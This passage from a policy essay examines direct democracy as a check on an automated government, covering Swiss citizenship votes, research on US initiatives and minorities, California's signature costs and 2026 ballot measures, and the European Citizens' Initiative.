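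In July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants have a right to appeal, so whoever rejects them must give reasons, which voters in a secret ballot cannot do. A 2004 ruling also cast doubt on votes at assemblies. About 600 municipalities then had to hand the decisions to elected councils.

The switch from popular votes to councils created a natural experiment because it came from outside and affected some municipalities but not others. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009, comparing each one before and after the switch while allowing for national changes from year to year. Under popular votes, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch to councils raised that rate by 1.2 percentage points, or about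 60%, and the increase grew over the next three years.

The rate counts new citizens per eligible foreigner rather than approvals per application, so some of the later growth could come from people who had been afraid to apply before. New applicants cannot explain the immediate rise, because applications took three to five years to reach a decision and the people already in the queue could not have foreseen the switch. The rate also did not change for foreigners married to Swiss citizens, whose applications went to a federal office throughout.

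Hainmueller and Hangartner think councils were more generous mainly because councillors had to justify a rejection and a court could overturn it. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils naturalised more people in the year after successful appeals, while municipalities with popular votes showed no such response. Of the 37 municipal secretaries who discussed the causes in interviews, 25 said that the duty to give reasons played a major role. The switch to councils made almost no difference in the least xenophobic municipalities and a large one in the most xenophobic, whereas it should have had a similar effect everywhere if councillors had simply liked immigrants more than their voters did.

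In 2008, 64% of voters rejected a federal initiative by the Swiss People's Party to restore the secret ballots and abolish the right of appeal. A majority that would discriminate in individual cases may still refuse to write that power into the constitution.

These municipal votes concerned individuals, whereas a trigger would concern general objectives. Hainmueller and Hangartner expect votes on whole groups to be harsher, because people tend to judge individuals more kindly than the groups they belong to. This is only a conjecture, and the 2008 result is some evidence against it. But like the municipal voters, people voting on an objective would not have to give reasons, so an automated government could not rely on them to justify harm to a minority. It could have an independent body publish the likely effects on each group before the vote, and let a court review the result.

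### The American dispute

American researchers have argued for decades about whether initiatives harm minorities. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined more than 30 years of votes on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, official languages and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

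The gap is large, but campaigners choose which measures to put forward, and they may attack a minority only where they expect to win. Gamble's figures also do not show what legislatures would have done in the same places. A 2005 review by Matsusaka, which Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, points out that legislatures passed almost all the South's segregation laws and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans.

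Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied to Gamble in 1998 that small communities are more likely than whole states to pass measures against minorities. Statewide votes on gay rights in the early 1990s support them. *The Correlates of Tolerance (1997)* reports that of the statewide anti-gay initiatives put to voters in Colorado, Idaho, Oregon and Maine, only Colorado's passed. The US Supreme Court later struck it down. But a few votes on one subject are weak evidence, and the Swiss minaret ban, passed in a nationwide vote, shows that large electorates can also approve such measures.

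Donovan later put more emphasis on the danger. In an election, a candidate's view on one minority is weighed alongside party loyalty and many other issues. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, argues that a vote on a group's rights involves fewer other considerations and can become a vote on whether people like the group. Opponents can also use an initiative to repeal what a minority has won in a legislature or court. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* gives the example of California, where voters approved an initiative repealing fair access to housing.

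Most initiatives are about other things, however. Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, used exit polls on 51 Californian ballot measures from 1978 to 2000 to see how often voters from each ethnic group were on the winning side. They then estimated the chance of winning for voters who were alike in income, education, age, party and so on:

| Voters | All measures | Issues minorities called most important | Measures aimed at minorities |
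|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |

Across all measures, the groups were on the winning side almost equally often. White voters were a large majority, but on average only 61% of them voted the same way. Measures aimed at minorities made up less than 5% of the total, but Latinos usually lost on these. In 1994, for example, 63% of white voters and 23% of Latinos supported Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants. It passed, though the courts later overturned it.

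Counting wins treats every measure as equally important. A Latino family might be on the winning side of ten votes on bonds and taxes and still lose far more from one that barred its children from their school. Hajnal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the indirect effects of initiatives, such as laws that politicians pass or drop because they fear an initiative. They also do not compare the results with what the legislature would have decided, so the Swiss switch to councils is stronger evidence of harm, although it covers only citizenship.

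A possible safeguard is to require more than a simple majority. This would help minorities block measures but could make it harder for them to pass their own. A 60% requirement would have stopped the minaret ban and Proposition 187, which won 59%, but not California's 1986 initiative making English the official language, which won 73%. It would also have defeated the Swiss fireworks initiative of 2026, which won 59.8%.

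## California: paid signatures and organised money

Californians, like the Swiss, can use a direct initiative to amend their constitution against the government's wishes, and they can also use it to pass ordinary laws. But a Californian campaign has only 180 days to collect its signatures, compared with 18 months for a Swiss committee. Most campaigns meet that deadline by paying people for each signature they collect, so a group usually needs several million dollars to get a popular vote, not counting advertising.

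### From filing to the ballot

Californians gained the right to put initiatives on the ballot in 1911, in a revolt against the railroads' control of the legislature, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Any adult citizen living in the state can start an initiative by sending a proposed law and a $2,000 fee to the attorney general. The state refunds the fee if the proposal reaches the ballot.

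The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) sets out the next steps. The attorney general posts the text for 30 days of public comment, and the sponsors can amend it until five days after that period ends. Two state offices estimate what the proposal would cost. The attorney general then writes a title and summary, which campaigners must print on every page that voters sign. Many people will read only the summary before signing. Unlike the Swiss Federal Chancellery, the attorney general is an elected politician who may oppose the proposal. An automated government should give the job of writing the title and summary to somebody with no stake in the result.

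The admissibility check is light. An initiative may cover only one subject, and courts can strike it down before or after the vote. In 2024 the state Supreme Court ruled a taxpayers' initiative unconstitutional and kept it off the ballot. Swiss courts cannot strike down federal initiatives.

An ordinary law, or statute, needs valid signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8%. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* lists the current requirements as 546,651 and 874,641, or roughly 2% and 3% of voting-age citizens, which is not far from Switzerland's 1.8%. The bigger difference is that California gives campaigns less time to collect signatures. A campaign for a constitutional amendment has to gather about 4,860 valid signatures a day, more than five times the Swiss pace after adjusting for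 the size of the electorate.

Tying the threshold to turnout also makes it vary widely. Few people voted for governor in 2014, so a statute then needed only 365,880 signatures. After the 2018 election it needed 623,212, 70% more, although the state's population had hardly grown. The number will change again after the election for governor in November 2026. A threshold based on a percentage of eligible voters would be steadier.

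Once a campaign has collected a quarter of the signatures it needs, the legislature must hold hearings on the proposal, but it cannot amend it or keep it off the ballot. Few proposals reach the ballot. Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* (2026), a page in an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts 43 initiatives filed for 2024, of which five qualified.

### Checking a million signatures with a sample

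County officials count the signatures and then check a random sample of them against the voter rolls. They take 3% or 500, whichever is larger, and use the sample to estimate how many signatures in the whole petition are valid. The California Secretary of State applies three cut-offs to the estimate:

- Below 95% of the requirement, the petition fails.
- Between 95% and 110%, officials must check every signature.
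- Above 110%, the initiative is eligible for the ballot without a further check.

The best-known petition of 2026, from the healthcare workers' union SEIU United Healthcare Workers West, proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Because it would amend the constitution, it needed an estimate of more than 962,106 valid signatures to avoid a full count. Hackeling (2026) reported for the Secretary of State in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26158* that the union had filed 1,617,675 signatures. Officials stopped checking with seven counties still to report, because the estimate had reached 980,438. They had examined 54,300 signatures, about one in thirty.

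People who sign twice cause a difficulty for this method. A 3% sample will contain both copies of a repeated signature only about once in 1,100 times, so each repeat that officials find implies many more that they missed. Let A be the number of signatures filed divided by the number sampled, v the valid signatures in the sample and d the repeats in it. The county's estimate is

A × v − A × (A − 1) × d

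In Alameda County the union filed 99,911 signatures and officials sampled 2,998, so A was about 33.3. They found 2,309 valid signatures, which projected to about 76,950 countywide. But they found 13 duplicates, and each one took about 1,077 off the estimate, leaving 62,945. Chance differences of a few duplicates in the sample can therefore change a county's estimate by thousands, which is a good reason to have a full count when the result is close.

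### What the signatures cost

A campaign has to collect more signatures than the law requires, because some will be invalid. The number it needs is

requirement ÷ validity rate

In the counties that had reported, the validity rate for the billionaire tax was 67.59%. Bloomberg's *In California's Wealth-Tax Fight, You Can Make $30,000 Collecting Signatures* (2026) found in April that circulators, the people who collect signatures, were earning up to $15 for each one. Winger (2026), in *New York Times Story on Paid Petitioners*, passes on the same figure from the newspaper. At that rate the union's bill would be

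874,641 ÷ 0.6759 ≈ 1,294,000 signatures

1,294,000 × $15 ≈ $19.4 million

This would be only just enough to pass a full count. To clear the 110% mark and avoid a full count, the union needed about 1,423,000 signatures, which would cost $21.4 million at $15 each. It filed nearly 200,000 more than that. The union may have paid less for many of the signatures, since $15 was the top rate, but the estimate leaves out printing, management and the petition companies' own charges. Signatures for a statute would cost about $12.1 million at the same validity rate.

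Careful signature collection saves money. Figures in *CA Voter ID and Save Prop 13 Petitions Achieve Sky High Validity*, by the campaign group Reform California, imply a validity rate of about 82% for its voter identification initiative. At that rate, the union could have met the basic requirement with about 233,000 fewer signatures and saved $3.5 million. The voter identification drive relied mainly on volunteers, which the Hoover Institution calls rare enough to be news. Volunteers may take more care than people paid by the signature, but one petition is not enough evidence to show this.

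The cost of gathering signatures has risen steeply in ten years. The table shows Ballotpedia's averages for measures that reached the ballot, not adjusted for inflation. Its *California ballot initiative petition signature costs* gives the figures for 2018 to 2024, and its *Ballot measure signature costs, 2026* (2026) gives those for 2016.

| Year | Average cost of a signature drive | Cost per required signature |
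|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.9 million | $6.20 |
| 2018 | $2.6 million | $6.07 |
| 2020 | $4.4 million | $7.22 |
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $16.18 |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | $15.08 |

The last column divides the cost by the number of signatures the law requires, not the number the campaign collects. If a campaign paid $15 per signature collected in 2026 and a third were invalid, its figure would be about $22.

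Circulators charge more as the deadline approaches, and in the spring of 2026 more than a dozen campaigns wanted them at once. One circulator told Bloomberg he expected to make close to $30,000 in a few months. At $15 per signature, that is about 2,000 signatures, and the billionaire tax petition alone would need about 650 circulators collecting that many. An opponent who starts a rival petition in the same months tends to push the price up further.

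States cannot ban paid circulators, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that such a ban violates free speech. Some states ban payment per signature instead, but Ballotpedia considers this likely to make petitions more expensive, because paying per signature is an efficient way to buy signatures. Ballotpedia also says that short collection periods may raise costs. An automated government could lengthen the period at almost no expense. With 18 months instead of 180 days, the billionaire tax campaign could have collected its signatures at a third of the speed, and volunteers might have collected more of them.

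### The billionaire tax and its rivals

Californians voted on 14 propositions on 3 November 2026. Nine were initiatives, and the legislature put the other five on the ballot (Ballotpedia, 2026). Echelman (2026) reports in *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* that the campaigns spent nearly $1 billion, the most ever for state ballot measures. The day before the election, Griffiths (2026) reported in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America* that they had raised $798.9 million. That was already more than in 2020, the previous record year, and made up two-thirds of the national total.

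The billionaire tax, Proposition 40, attracted the most money. Its opponents campaigned for a no vote and also paid to qualify two initiatives of their own. One proposed auditing programmes funded by new special taxes and banning the enforcement of new taxes that are exempt from the state's spending limit. The other, Proposition 42, proposed banning retroactive taxes and new taxes on personal assets and savings. Its sponsors filed more than 1.6 million signatures, according to Ballotpedia, about as many as the union had filed for the billionaire tax.

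If two conflicting propositions both pass in California, the one with more yes votes prevails. Proposition 42 also included a clause that would then make it override the other measure entirely. So the opponents could win either by persuading a majority to reject the tax or by letting it pass and getting more yes votes for the ban.

Opponents of the tax defeated it, with 52% voting against, and narrowly won approval for the ban in Proposition 42, as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026) reports. Supporters of a wealth tax are now worse off than if they had never filed their petition. The legislature cannot repeal the ban, so they would have to persuade voters to undo it as well as to pass a tax.

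In California anyone who can pay for the signatures can put a rival text on the same ballot, whereas in Switzerland only Parliament could have done so, as a counter-proposal. California voters who like both texts also cannot mark which one they prefer, as Swiss voters can.

By Griffiths' figures, supporters of the tax had raised $33.2 million by late October and opponents $140.5 million, or about four times as much. ABC News puts the ratio at ten to one. The two ratios probably differ because of Proposition 42, since the main committee opposing the tax worked on both measures and raised more than $333 million. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) attributes nearly a third of that total to Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

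Only 52% voted against the tax, so such an advantage could easily have decided the result. But Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed it, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which are often on the same side as the unions. Critics warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax, and some billionaires had already begun to cut their ties with California. Voters with household incomes under $100,000 would not have paid the tax, but only about half of them supported it in an Associated Press poll.

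### Qualified petitions as bargaining tools

Since 2014, sponsors have been able to withdraw an initiative, even after collecting all the signatures, until the Secretary of State certifies it for the ballot. Certification takes place 131 days before the election, so the 2026 deadline was 25 June. In the days before that deadline, three deals removed six measures from the ballot, five of them initiatives and one an amendment proposed by the legislature.

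| Parties to the deal | What one side withdrew | What the other side withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and the Consumer Attorneys of California | A guarantee that car accident victims keep at least 75% of their damages, which would limit lawyers' fees | Fingerprint checks for rideshare drivers, reports of sexual assaults and stricter legal duties for the companies |
| SEIU United Healthcare Workers West and the California Hospital Association | A $450,000 limit on the pay of healthcare executives | A requirement that healthcare unions get members' approval for spending on ballot measures |
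| Taxpayer and business groups and the legislature | A two-thirds vote for local taxes proposed by initiative, which would also cancel some existing taxes | A rule that an initiative demanding a higher majority must win by that majority itself |

The legislature put a milder amendment on the ballot in exchange for the taxpayers' withdrawal. It kept the two-thirds vote but dropped the cancellation of past taxes. Ballotpedia describes the other two deals as straightforward exchanges in which each side gave up its own initiative.

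A petition can be worth a lot in such a deal even if voters would probably reject it. Let p be the chance that the initiative passes, L the opponent's loss if it does, and C what the opponent would spend on fighting it. The opponent gains from any deal that costs less than

p × L + C

If the sponsor would gain G from a victory and spend K on the campaign, the sponsor does better with any deal worth more than

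p × G − K

In an invented example, an initiative has a 10% chance of passing. It would cost an industry $300 million, and the industry would spend $80 million to defeat it. The industry should be willing to give up as much as $110 million (the $80 million plus 10% of $300 million) to have the initiative withdrawn. If the sponsor would gain $200 million from winning but must spend $40 million on the campaign, it can expect to lose $20 million on average by going to the ballot, so almost any offer is better. By then, the money already spent on signatures doesn't affect either side's decision. A group with $12 million for a signature drive can therefore get the industry to negotiate.

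This may also explain why some pairs of initiatives have so little to do with each other. One initiative would have limited hospital executives' pay, and another would have controlled a union's political spending. Each would have hurt the other side badly, and both were dropped on the same day.

Deals can produce better law. Voters can only accept or reject an initiative as written, including any drafting mistakes, while negotiation lets the legislature fix them. The threat of an initiative does not always produce a deal. In June the healthcare union offered to cut the billionaire tax from 5% to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered it fundamentally flawed. The talks failed and the union lost at the polls.

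Petitions carry a notice that the sponsors may withdraw them, but nobody asks the signers whether they accept the terms of a withdrawal. Swiss signers have no say either, but their committees usually withdraw in return for a published counter-proposal. Under an automated government, a supplier of the software might qualify a petition to change an objective, then drop it in exchange for a better contract. This would be harder if sponsors could withdraw only after the authority had formally adopted a published alternative, and if a fixed share of the signers could still insist on the vote.

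### The AI initiatives of 2026

Ballotpedia's April 2026 list includes six initiatives on AI, two of which began as competitors. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on films, apps and games, wanted to bar minors from certain chatbots, ban smartphones during the school day and set damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had its own initiative on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner.

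In January the two organisations merged their proposals. The joint initiative would have required developers to restrict what chatbots show to minors, submit to independent safety audits and stop chatbots from encouraging isolation or romantic attachment. Ballotpedia's summary includes neither the smartphone ban nor the damages. The merger gave the nonprofit a partner that could easily afford the signatures, and spared OpenAI a public fight against a children's charity. It also let OpenAI help write the rules for its own product. The two organisations shelved the initiative in February, so none of the three versions went to a vote.

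The other three proposals, which also did not reach the ballot, would have created public bodies to supervise AI companies. One body would have licensed AI systems by their capabilities, another would have approved companies' plans for serving the public interest, and a third would have overseen nonprofit research organisations that develop AI.

Alexander Oldham, the sponsor of an AI initiative, withdrew and alleged intimidation. His claim is unproven, but California's rules do leave sponsors exposed. *Elections Code section 9001*, as published by Public.Law, requires every sponsor to sign a declaration of citizenship and residence and provide public contact information. A private person may be unable to cope with attention that an organisation with lawyers and a press office could handle, and if that person is the only sponsor, their withdrawal ends the petition. A committee like Switzerland's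 spreads the pressure, so it seems better suited to a petition against a powerful operator.

### Rules that are hard to change afterwards

A company that expects strict regulation has a reason to write a milder version and take it to the voters, because the legislature generally cannot amend an initiative statute unless the initiative allows it. Most modern initiatives do allow amendments, according to the Hoover Institution, but typically only by a two-thirds vote and only if the amendment is consistent with the initiative's purpose.

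An ordinary law needs 41 of the 80 votes in the California Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, while a two-thirds majority needs 54 and 27. Fourteen senators could therefore block a change that requires two-thirds, even if every other legislator wanted it. If an initiative required an annual audit of chatbots and the audits missed most of the harm, making them stricter would need the two-thirds vote. A company could still argue in court that the stricter audits went beyond the initiative's purpose.

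Uber, Lyft and other companies wrote Proposition 22 of 2020 to keep their drivers from becoming employees, spent about $200 million on the campaign and won. Most amendments to it need a seven-eighths vote in each chamber of the legislature, so six senators can block them.

Supporters of such clauses fairly point out that without one, the legislature could amend the statute only by going back to the voters. A high vote threshold also protects strong rules from lobbyists, who might otherwise persuade a bare majority to weaken them the following year. But the threshold protects whatever the sponsor wrote, whether strong or weak, and no one else had a chance to choose the wording.

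Software makes this more serious, because a rule written for one system may fit its successor badly. If voters fix the weight given to road injuries and engineers then replace the traffic model, the same weight could produce quite different streets. An expiry date would help, since somebody would have to defend the objective again after, say, six years. An initiative could also let an ordinary majority strengthen a protection and require two-thirds only to weaken it, provided the initiative clearly defines which changes count as strengthening and which as weakening.

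### How far money decides the result

An initiative would be a poor check on an operator or its suppliers if money alone decided the result. Political scientists have studied the influence of money on initiatives for decades, and their findings are more mixed than one would expect from the amounts spent.

Elisabeth Gerber's 1999 book *The Populist Paradox* distinguishes economic groups, such as businesses and professional associations, from citizen groups with many individual members. Economic groups have more money, but Gerber found that they seldom persuade a statewide majority to give up the status quo for a new law, and that initiatives supported mainly by citizen groups passed more often. Money was more useful for blocking change, because opponents only have to make voters doubt a proposal.

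In 2022, online betting companies paid $18.8 million for signatures alone to qualify Proposition 27, which would have legalised their business in California, but more than four in five voters rejected it. An industry can also pay to block a law through a veto referendum, as the bail industry did when it funded the petition against California's bail reform.

In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser argue that this picture understates how much spending in favour of an initiative helps it pass. Sponsors spend most when they fear defeat, so a popular initiative may pass on a small budget while a doubtful one fails after an expensive campaign. A simple comparison therefore makes money look useless or even harmful. Comparing people who take a medicine with people who don't is misleading for the same reason, because those who take it were sicker to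 begin with.

To get round this, the three researchers used instrumental variables, a statistical method that isolates differences in spending caused by something other than the measure's own prospects. They applied it to Californian propositions from 1976 to 2004, and for some of these they also compared early polls with final results. In both analyses, spending in favour substantially raised an initiative's chance of passing, and spending against lowered it. The method assumes that the source of the spending differences affects the vote only through spending. Nobody can fully prove this, but the agreement with the poll comparison makes the result more believable. The success of Propositions 22 and 42 fits this result better than it fits Gerber's account.

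Even so, money can change individual results without moving policy away from what most people want. In the 2004 book *For the Many or the Few*, John Matsusaka compared American states with and without the initiative over the last three decades of the twentieth century. Initiative states taxed and spent less, moved spending from state to local government, and relied more on fees and less on general taxes. Opinion surveys showed majorities in favour of all three changes, which should have been unpopular if rich interests had captured the process.

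Matsusaka returned to the question in 2010, comparing state policy with majority opinion on ten prominent issues in all 50 states. The two matched 59% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance, and a match was 18 to 19 percentage points more likely in states with the initiative. Part of the effect may come from laws that legislators pass because they fear an initiative. But states that adopted the initiative, most of them in the West, differ from the others in many ways, and not every study has found the same result. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies in 2012 and found that policy matched majority opinion only half the time. In their results, professional legislatures, term limits and the attention an issue received had more influence than the initiative.

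On balance, money does not seem to control the whole process. Voters do reject expensive campaigns, and initiatives seem at least as likely to bring policy closer to majority opinion as to take it further away. Money has more influence at the earlier stage, where it determines which questions reach voters. Every initiative that qualified for the 2024 ballot had a signature drive costing more than $7 million. Matsusaka's surveys cannot account for proposals that most people would have liked but nobody could afford to circulate.

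A complaint about an automated government's objectives could easily lack a wealthy backer. A small change in how a benefits system weighs disability against income might matter a great deal to people who have no money and be worth nothing to anyone who does. The company that supplies the system, however, could pay for a petition out of a single contract.

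## The European Citizens' Initiative: a duty to answer but not to act

Organisers have been able to use the European Citizens' Initiative since April 2012. Signatures cost far less than in California, but they cannot bring about a popular vote. Once a million EU citizens have signed, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must publish a reply with its reasons, though it may refuse everything they asked for, which makes the instrument an agenda initiative.

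Fourteen initiatives had gathered enough valid signatures by February 2026. Their organisers reported funding ranging from nothing to €2.2 million, and eight reported less than €300,000, according to the European Commission's statistics in *European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026). Even the best-funded campaign had at most about €2.20 for each valid signature. People with a complaint about a benefits system could raise such sums more easily than the millions a Californian signature drive costs, though they would still need an organisation. In *From Petition to Policy*, a study of ten successful initiatives, Brandt (2026) observes that well-funded or highly organised interest groups often lead them.

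### From seven organisers to a reply

At least seven EU citizens, living in seven different member states, form a committee and ask the Commission to register their proposal. The Commission normally has two months to decide. If it registers the proposal, the committee chooses a starting date within the next six months and then has 12 months to collect a million signatures, on paper or online. A million is about 0.2% of the EU's 450 million people, whereas a Swiss committee needs signatures from about 1% of the country's population.

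The campaign must also reach a minimum number of signatures in at least seven member states. In 2020 the minimums ranged from 4,230 in Malta to 67,680 in Germany. These are low enough that a campaign can collect nearly all its signatures in one large country.

National authorities have three months to check the signatures. The Commission has no part in the count, so it cannot obstruct it as Venezuela's government did when under challenge. The committee then submits the initiative. Commission officials meet the organisers, the European Parliament holds a public hearing, and within six months the Commission must set out what it will do, if anything, and why.

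The Commission registered an initiative to suspend the EU's association agreement with Israel on 13 January 2026. The organisers stopped collecting on 15 July with 1,300,129 signatures, according to The ECI Campaign's *ONGOING ECIs* (2026), a list kept by a group that promotes the instrument. National authorities accepted 1,117,104 of them, or 86%, and the initiative reached the minimum number of signatures in 12 countries, as The Brussels Times' *EU faces pressure to suspend Israel trade deal after landmark petition* (2026) reports. The organisers submitted it on 12 November, so the Commission must reply by 12 May 2027, which is 16 months after registration even though the campaign was unusually quick.

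### An authority that screens petitions addressed to itself

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can amend, adopt or reject its proposals. The Commission therefore decides whether to act on a successful initiative and what any draft law will contain. It also decides whether organisers may collect signatures.

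The operator of an automated administrator could easily hold the same powers. It would receive petitions, decide which were admissible and employ the engineers who would make any change. It might also be under less control than the Commission, which Parliament can dismiss and whose decisions the EU's courts can annul.

CDE Almería's *La Comisión registra la Iniciativa Ciudadana Europea sobre transporte accesible y sostenible*, a notice from a European documentation centre, lists what the Commission looks for in its admissibility check. It can refuse an initiative that is

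- manifestly outside its powers to propose laws,
- manifestly abusive, frivolous or vexatious, or
- manifestly contrary to the EU's values.

By its own figures, the European Commission turned down 30% of proposals in the early years because it considered them outside its powers. ECAS (2014), a citizens' organisation in Brussels, complained that the Commission had applied this test too narrowly in some cases and arbitrarily in others.

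A wrongful refusal can do lasting damage. In 2014 the Commission refused to register "Stop TTIP", an initiative against a planned trade agreement with the United States. The organisers ran an unofficial petition instead and had 3.26 million signatures by 2015, none of which counted towards an official initiative. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the refusal in May 2017, and the Commission registered the initiative in July. The ECI Campaign notes that the organisers no longer intended to collect signatures by then.

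Under rules that took effect in 2020, if the Commission sees a legal problem, it tells the organisers, who can revise the proposal, keep it as it is or withdraw it. The Commission can also register only part of an initiative. Between 2020 and 2023 it received 40 requests, registered 37 (eight after revision) and refused one, according to the European Law Blog (2024).

This was probably a great improvement for most organisers. But the refusal rate can also fall because organisers remove whatever the Commission objects to before anyone has signed, and the public record of refusals would not show how much they gave up. Registration can also limit an initiative in other ways. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission will examine European citizens’ initiative calling for EU financial support* explains that when the Commission registered "My Voice, My Choice", which asked for EU funding for safe abortions,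 it specified that it could act only if this did not undermine member states' own healthcare and ethical choices.

In July 2026 the Commission refused an initiative for conflicting with the EU's values for the first time, according to Remlinger's *Save Europe Act* (2026). The initiative promoted "remigration", meaning the mass return of immigrants to their countries of origin. The EU's check is broader here than Switzerland's, which did not block the minaret ban, but it is harder to apply neutrally. The Commission says it does not consider a policy's merits at this stage, according to Identity Week's *Commission concludes eligibility checks for two European citizens initiatives*, yet it can hardly decide whether a policy is discriminatory without considering its effects on people. The case is now before the General Court.

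The Commission does register some initiatives that oppose its own policies. On the same day, it registered one against digital identity and online age verification, both of which it has promoted. Still, petitioners should not have to rely on the body they are challenging to treat them fairly. If an automated government's operator kept control of the admissibility check, a court would need to hear appeals within weeks, because after three years the software, and perhaps the dispute itself, would have changed.

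### Fifteen initiatives and fourteen replies

The European Commission had registered 131 initiatives by May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens challenge EU to protect nature, tackle habitat fragmentation* (2026), and the Commission announced four more in July. The initiative on Israel is the fifteenth to gather enough valid signatures, and the Commission has answered the other 14.

Many campaigns fall far short of a million signatures. An initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance, one of the few aimed at governments' use of software, closed in 2022 with 78,092.

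Success at this stage rarely leads to a law. By early 2026, the Commission had answered 12 initiatives, but only two had produced concrete changes in EU law, according to *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative* by PISM, a Polish research institute. The Commission has claimed more, including campaigns on bees and shark fins, according to The Brussels Times' *European Citizens’ Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* (2026). The total depends on what one counts, as these six cases show. Most of the details come from Brandt.

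| Initiative | Main demand | Commission's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Vivisection | A ban on animal testing | 2015: no new law, but more support for alternatives | A scientific conference in 2016 |
| Ban Glyphosate | A ban on the weedkiller | 2017: no ban, but more openness about safety studies | A 2019 law on transparency in food safety |
| Save Bees and Farmers | No synthetic pesticides by 2035 | 2023: no new proposal, since two pending laws would help | The Commission withdrew one, on pesticides; the other, on restoring nature, passed in 2024 |
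| Stop Finning | A ban on trade in detached shark fins | 2023: an assessment of possible measures | New customs codes to track the trade, but no proposed ban by 2025 |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | A legislative plan to end animal testing | 2023: a plan without legislation | The plan, in June 2026 |
| Fur Free Europe | A ban on fur farming and fur sales | 2023: a scientific opinion and consultations before any decision | The scientific opinion, in July 2025 |

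Neither the customs codes nor the law on restoring nature is good evidence that a petition caused a law. The customs codes are legally binding, but they only make the trade easier to measure. The restoration law is substantial, but the Commission had proposed it before replying to the initiative on bees.

The case for the drinking water initiative is stronger. Right2Water, the first initiative to succeed, asked the EU to recognise a human right to water and to keep water services out of market liberalisation. In its reply of March 2014 the Commission promised a public consultation on the Drinking Water Directive, better data and more dialogue, but did not propose to recognise the right. Four years later it proposed a revised directive "in reaction to the initiative" (European Commission, *Water and sanitation are a human right!*). The directive requires member states to improve access to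 water, especially for vulnerable and marginalised people. It came into force in January 2021, seven years after the organisers submitted their signatures, and governments had two more years to apply it.

The campaign may have had an earlier success in 2013, when EU negotiators removed water services from a planned law on concessions (contracts that let companies run public services). Brandt attributes this partly to good timing, because the law was still under negotiation and the Commission already had its own concerns. No one knows how much of either law the EU would have passed without the petition.

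Two replies from 2026 also stopped short of legislation. One answered "My Voice, My Choice", an initiative on unsafe abortions that had collected about 1.2 million signatures and had the public support of the prime ministers of Denmark, Estonia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. The Commission gave this reply, its twelfth since 2012, on 26 February, according to European Interest's *Commission addresses the European Citizens’ Initiative on unsafe abortions in the EU*. It declined to create a new fund but confirmed that governments could choose to use an existing EU programme, the European Social Fund Plus. The Good Lobby's *My Voice My Choice wins but other ECI still await* (2026) calls this a genuine but modest step. Some women may benefit sooner than they would have from a new law, but abortion care has to compete for money with the programme's many other purposes.

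"Stop Destroying Videogames" began after the publisher Ubisoft shut down its game *The Crew* in 2024. Many games stop working when the publisher turns off its servers. The organisers wanted publishers to leave games playable and to stop disabling them remotely after sale (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026, *Stop Killing Videogames*). They gathered over 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the minimum number of signatures in 24 member states.

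On 16 June the Commission answered that it could not propose such an obligation at this stage, partly because of publishers' intellectual property rights. It would instead start talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary industry code and tell consumers more about their existing rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal* (2026) reports that the Commission also argued a legal duty "would not be proportionate".

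Intellectual property rights do limit what the EU can do, but much of copyright law is EU law, which the Commission can propose to amend. Proportionality, by contrast, is a judgement about whether the benefit to players justifies the burden on publishers, and 1.29 million people had just disagreed with the Commission about that. A software operator might similarly tell petitioners that the system cannot pursue their objective when the real reason is that the change would be expensive.

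Citizens cannot use an initiative to ask for a voluntary code. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects ECI registration calling for initiatives on ethics*, the Commission once refused to register an initiative on ethical standards for election candidates because it sought a recommendation and a voluntary code of conduct, and only requests for legal acts qualify. Organisers must therefore ask for a law even if they would accept a weaker measure, which the Commission is free to offer in response.

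It is too early to call the 2026 replies failures, since the reply on drinking water did not promise a law either. But once the Commission has replied, it has no deadline for reconsidering, and the signers can make it reconsider only by starting a new initiative.

### What the courts will enforce

"One of Us" was an initiative to end EU funding for research, aid and health programmes that involve destroying human embryos. More than 1.7 million people signed it, the most for any initiative so far. In May 2014 the Commission refused to propose anything, saying that existing law already balanced scientific freedom with ethical concerns.

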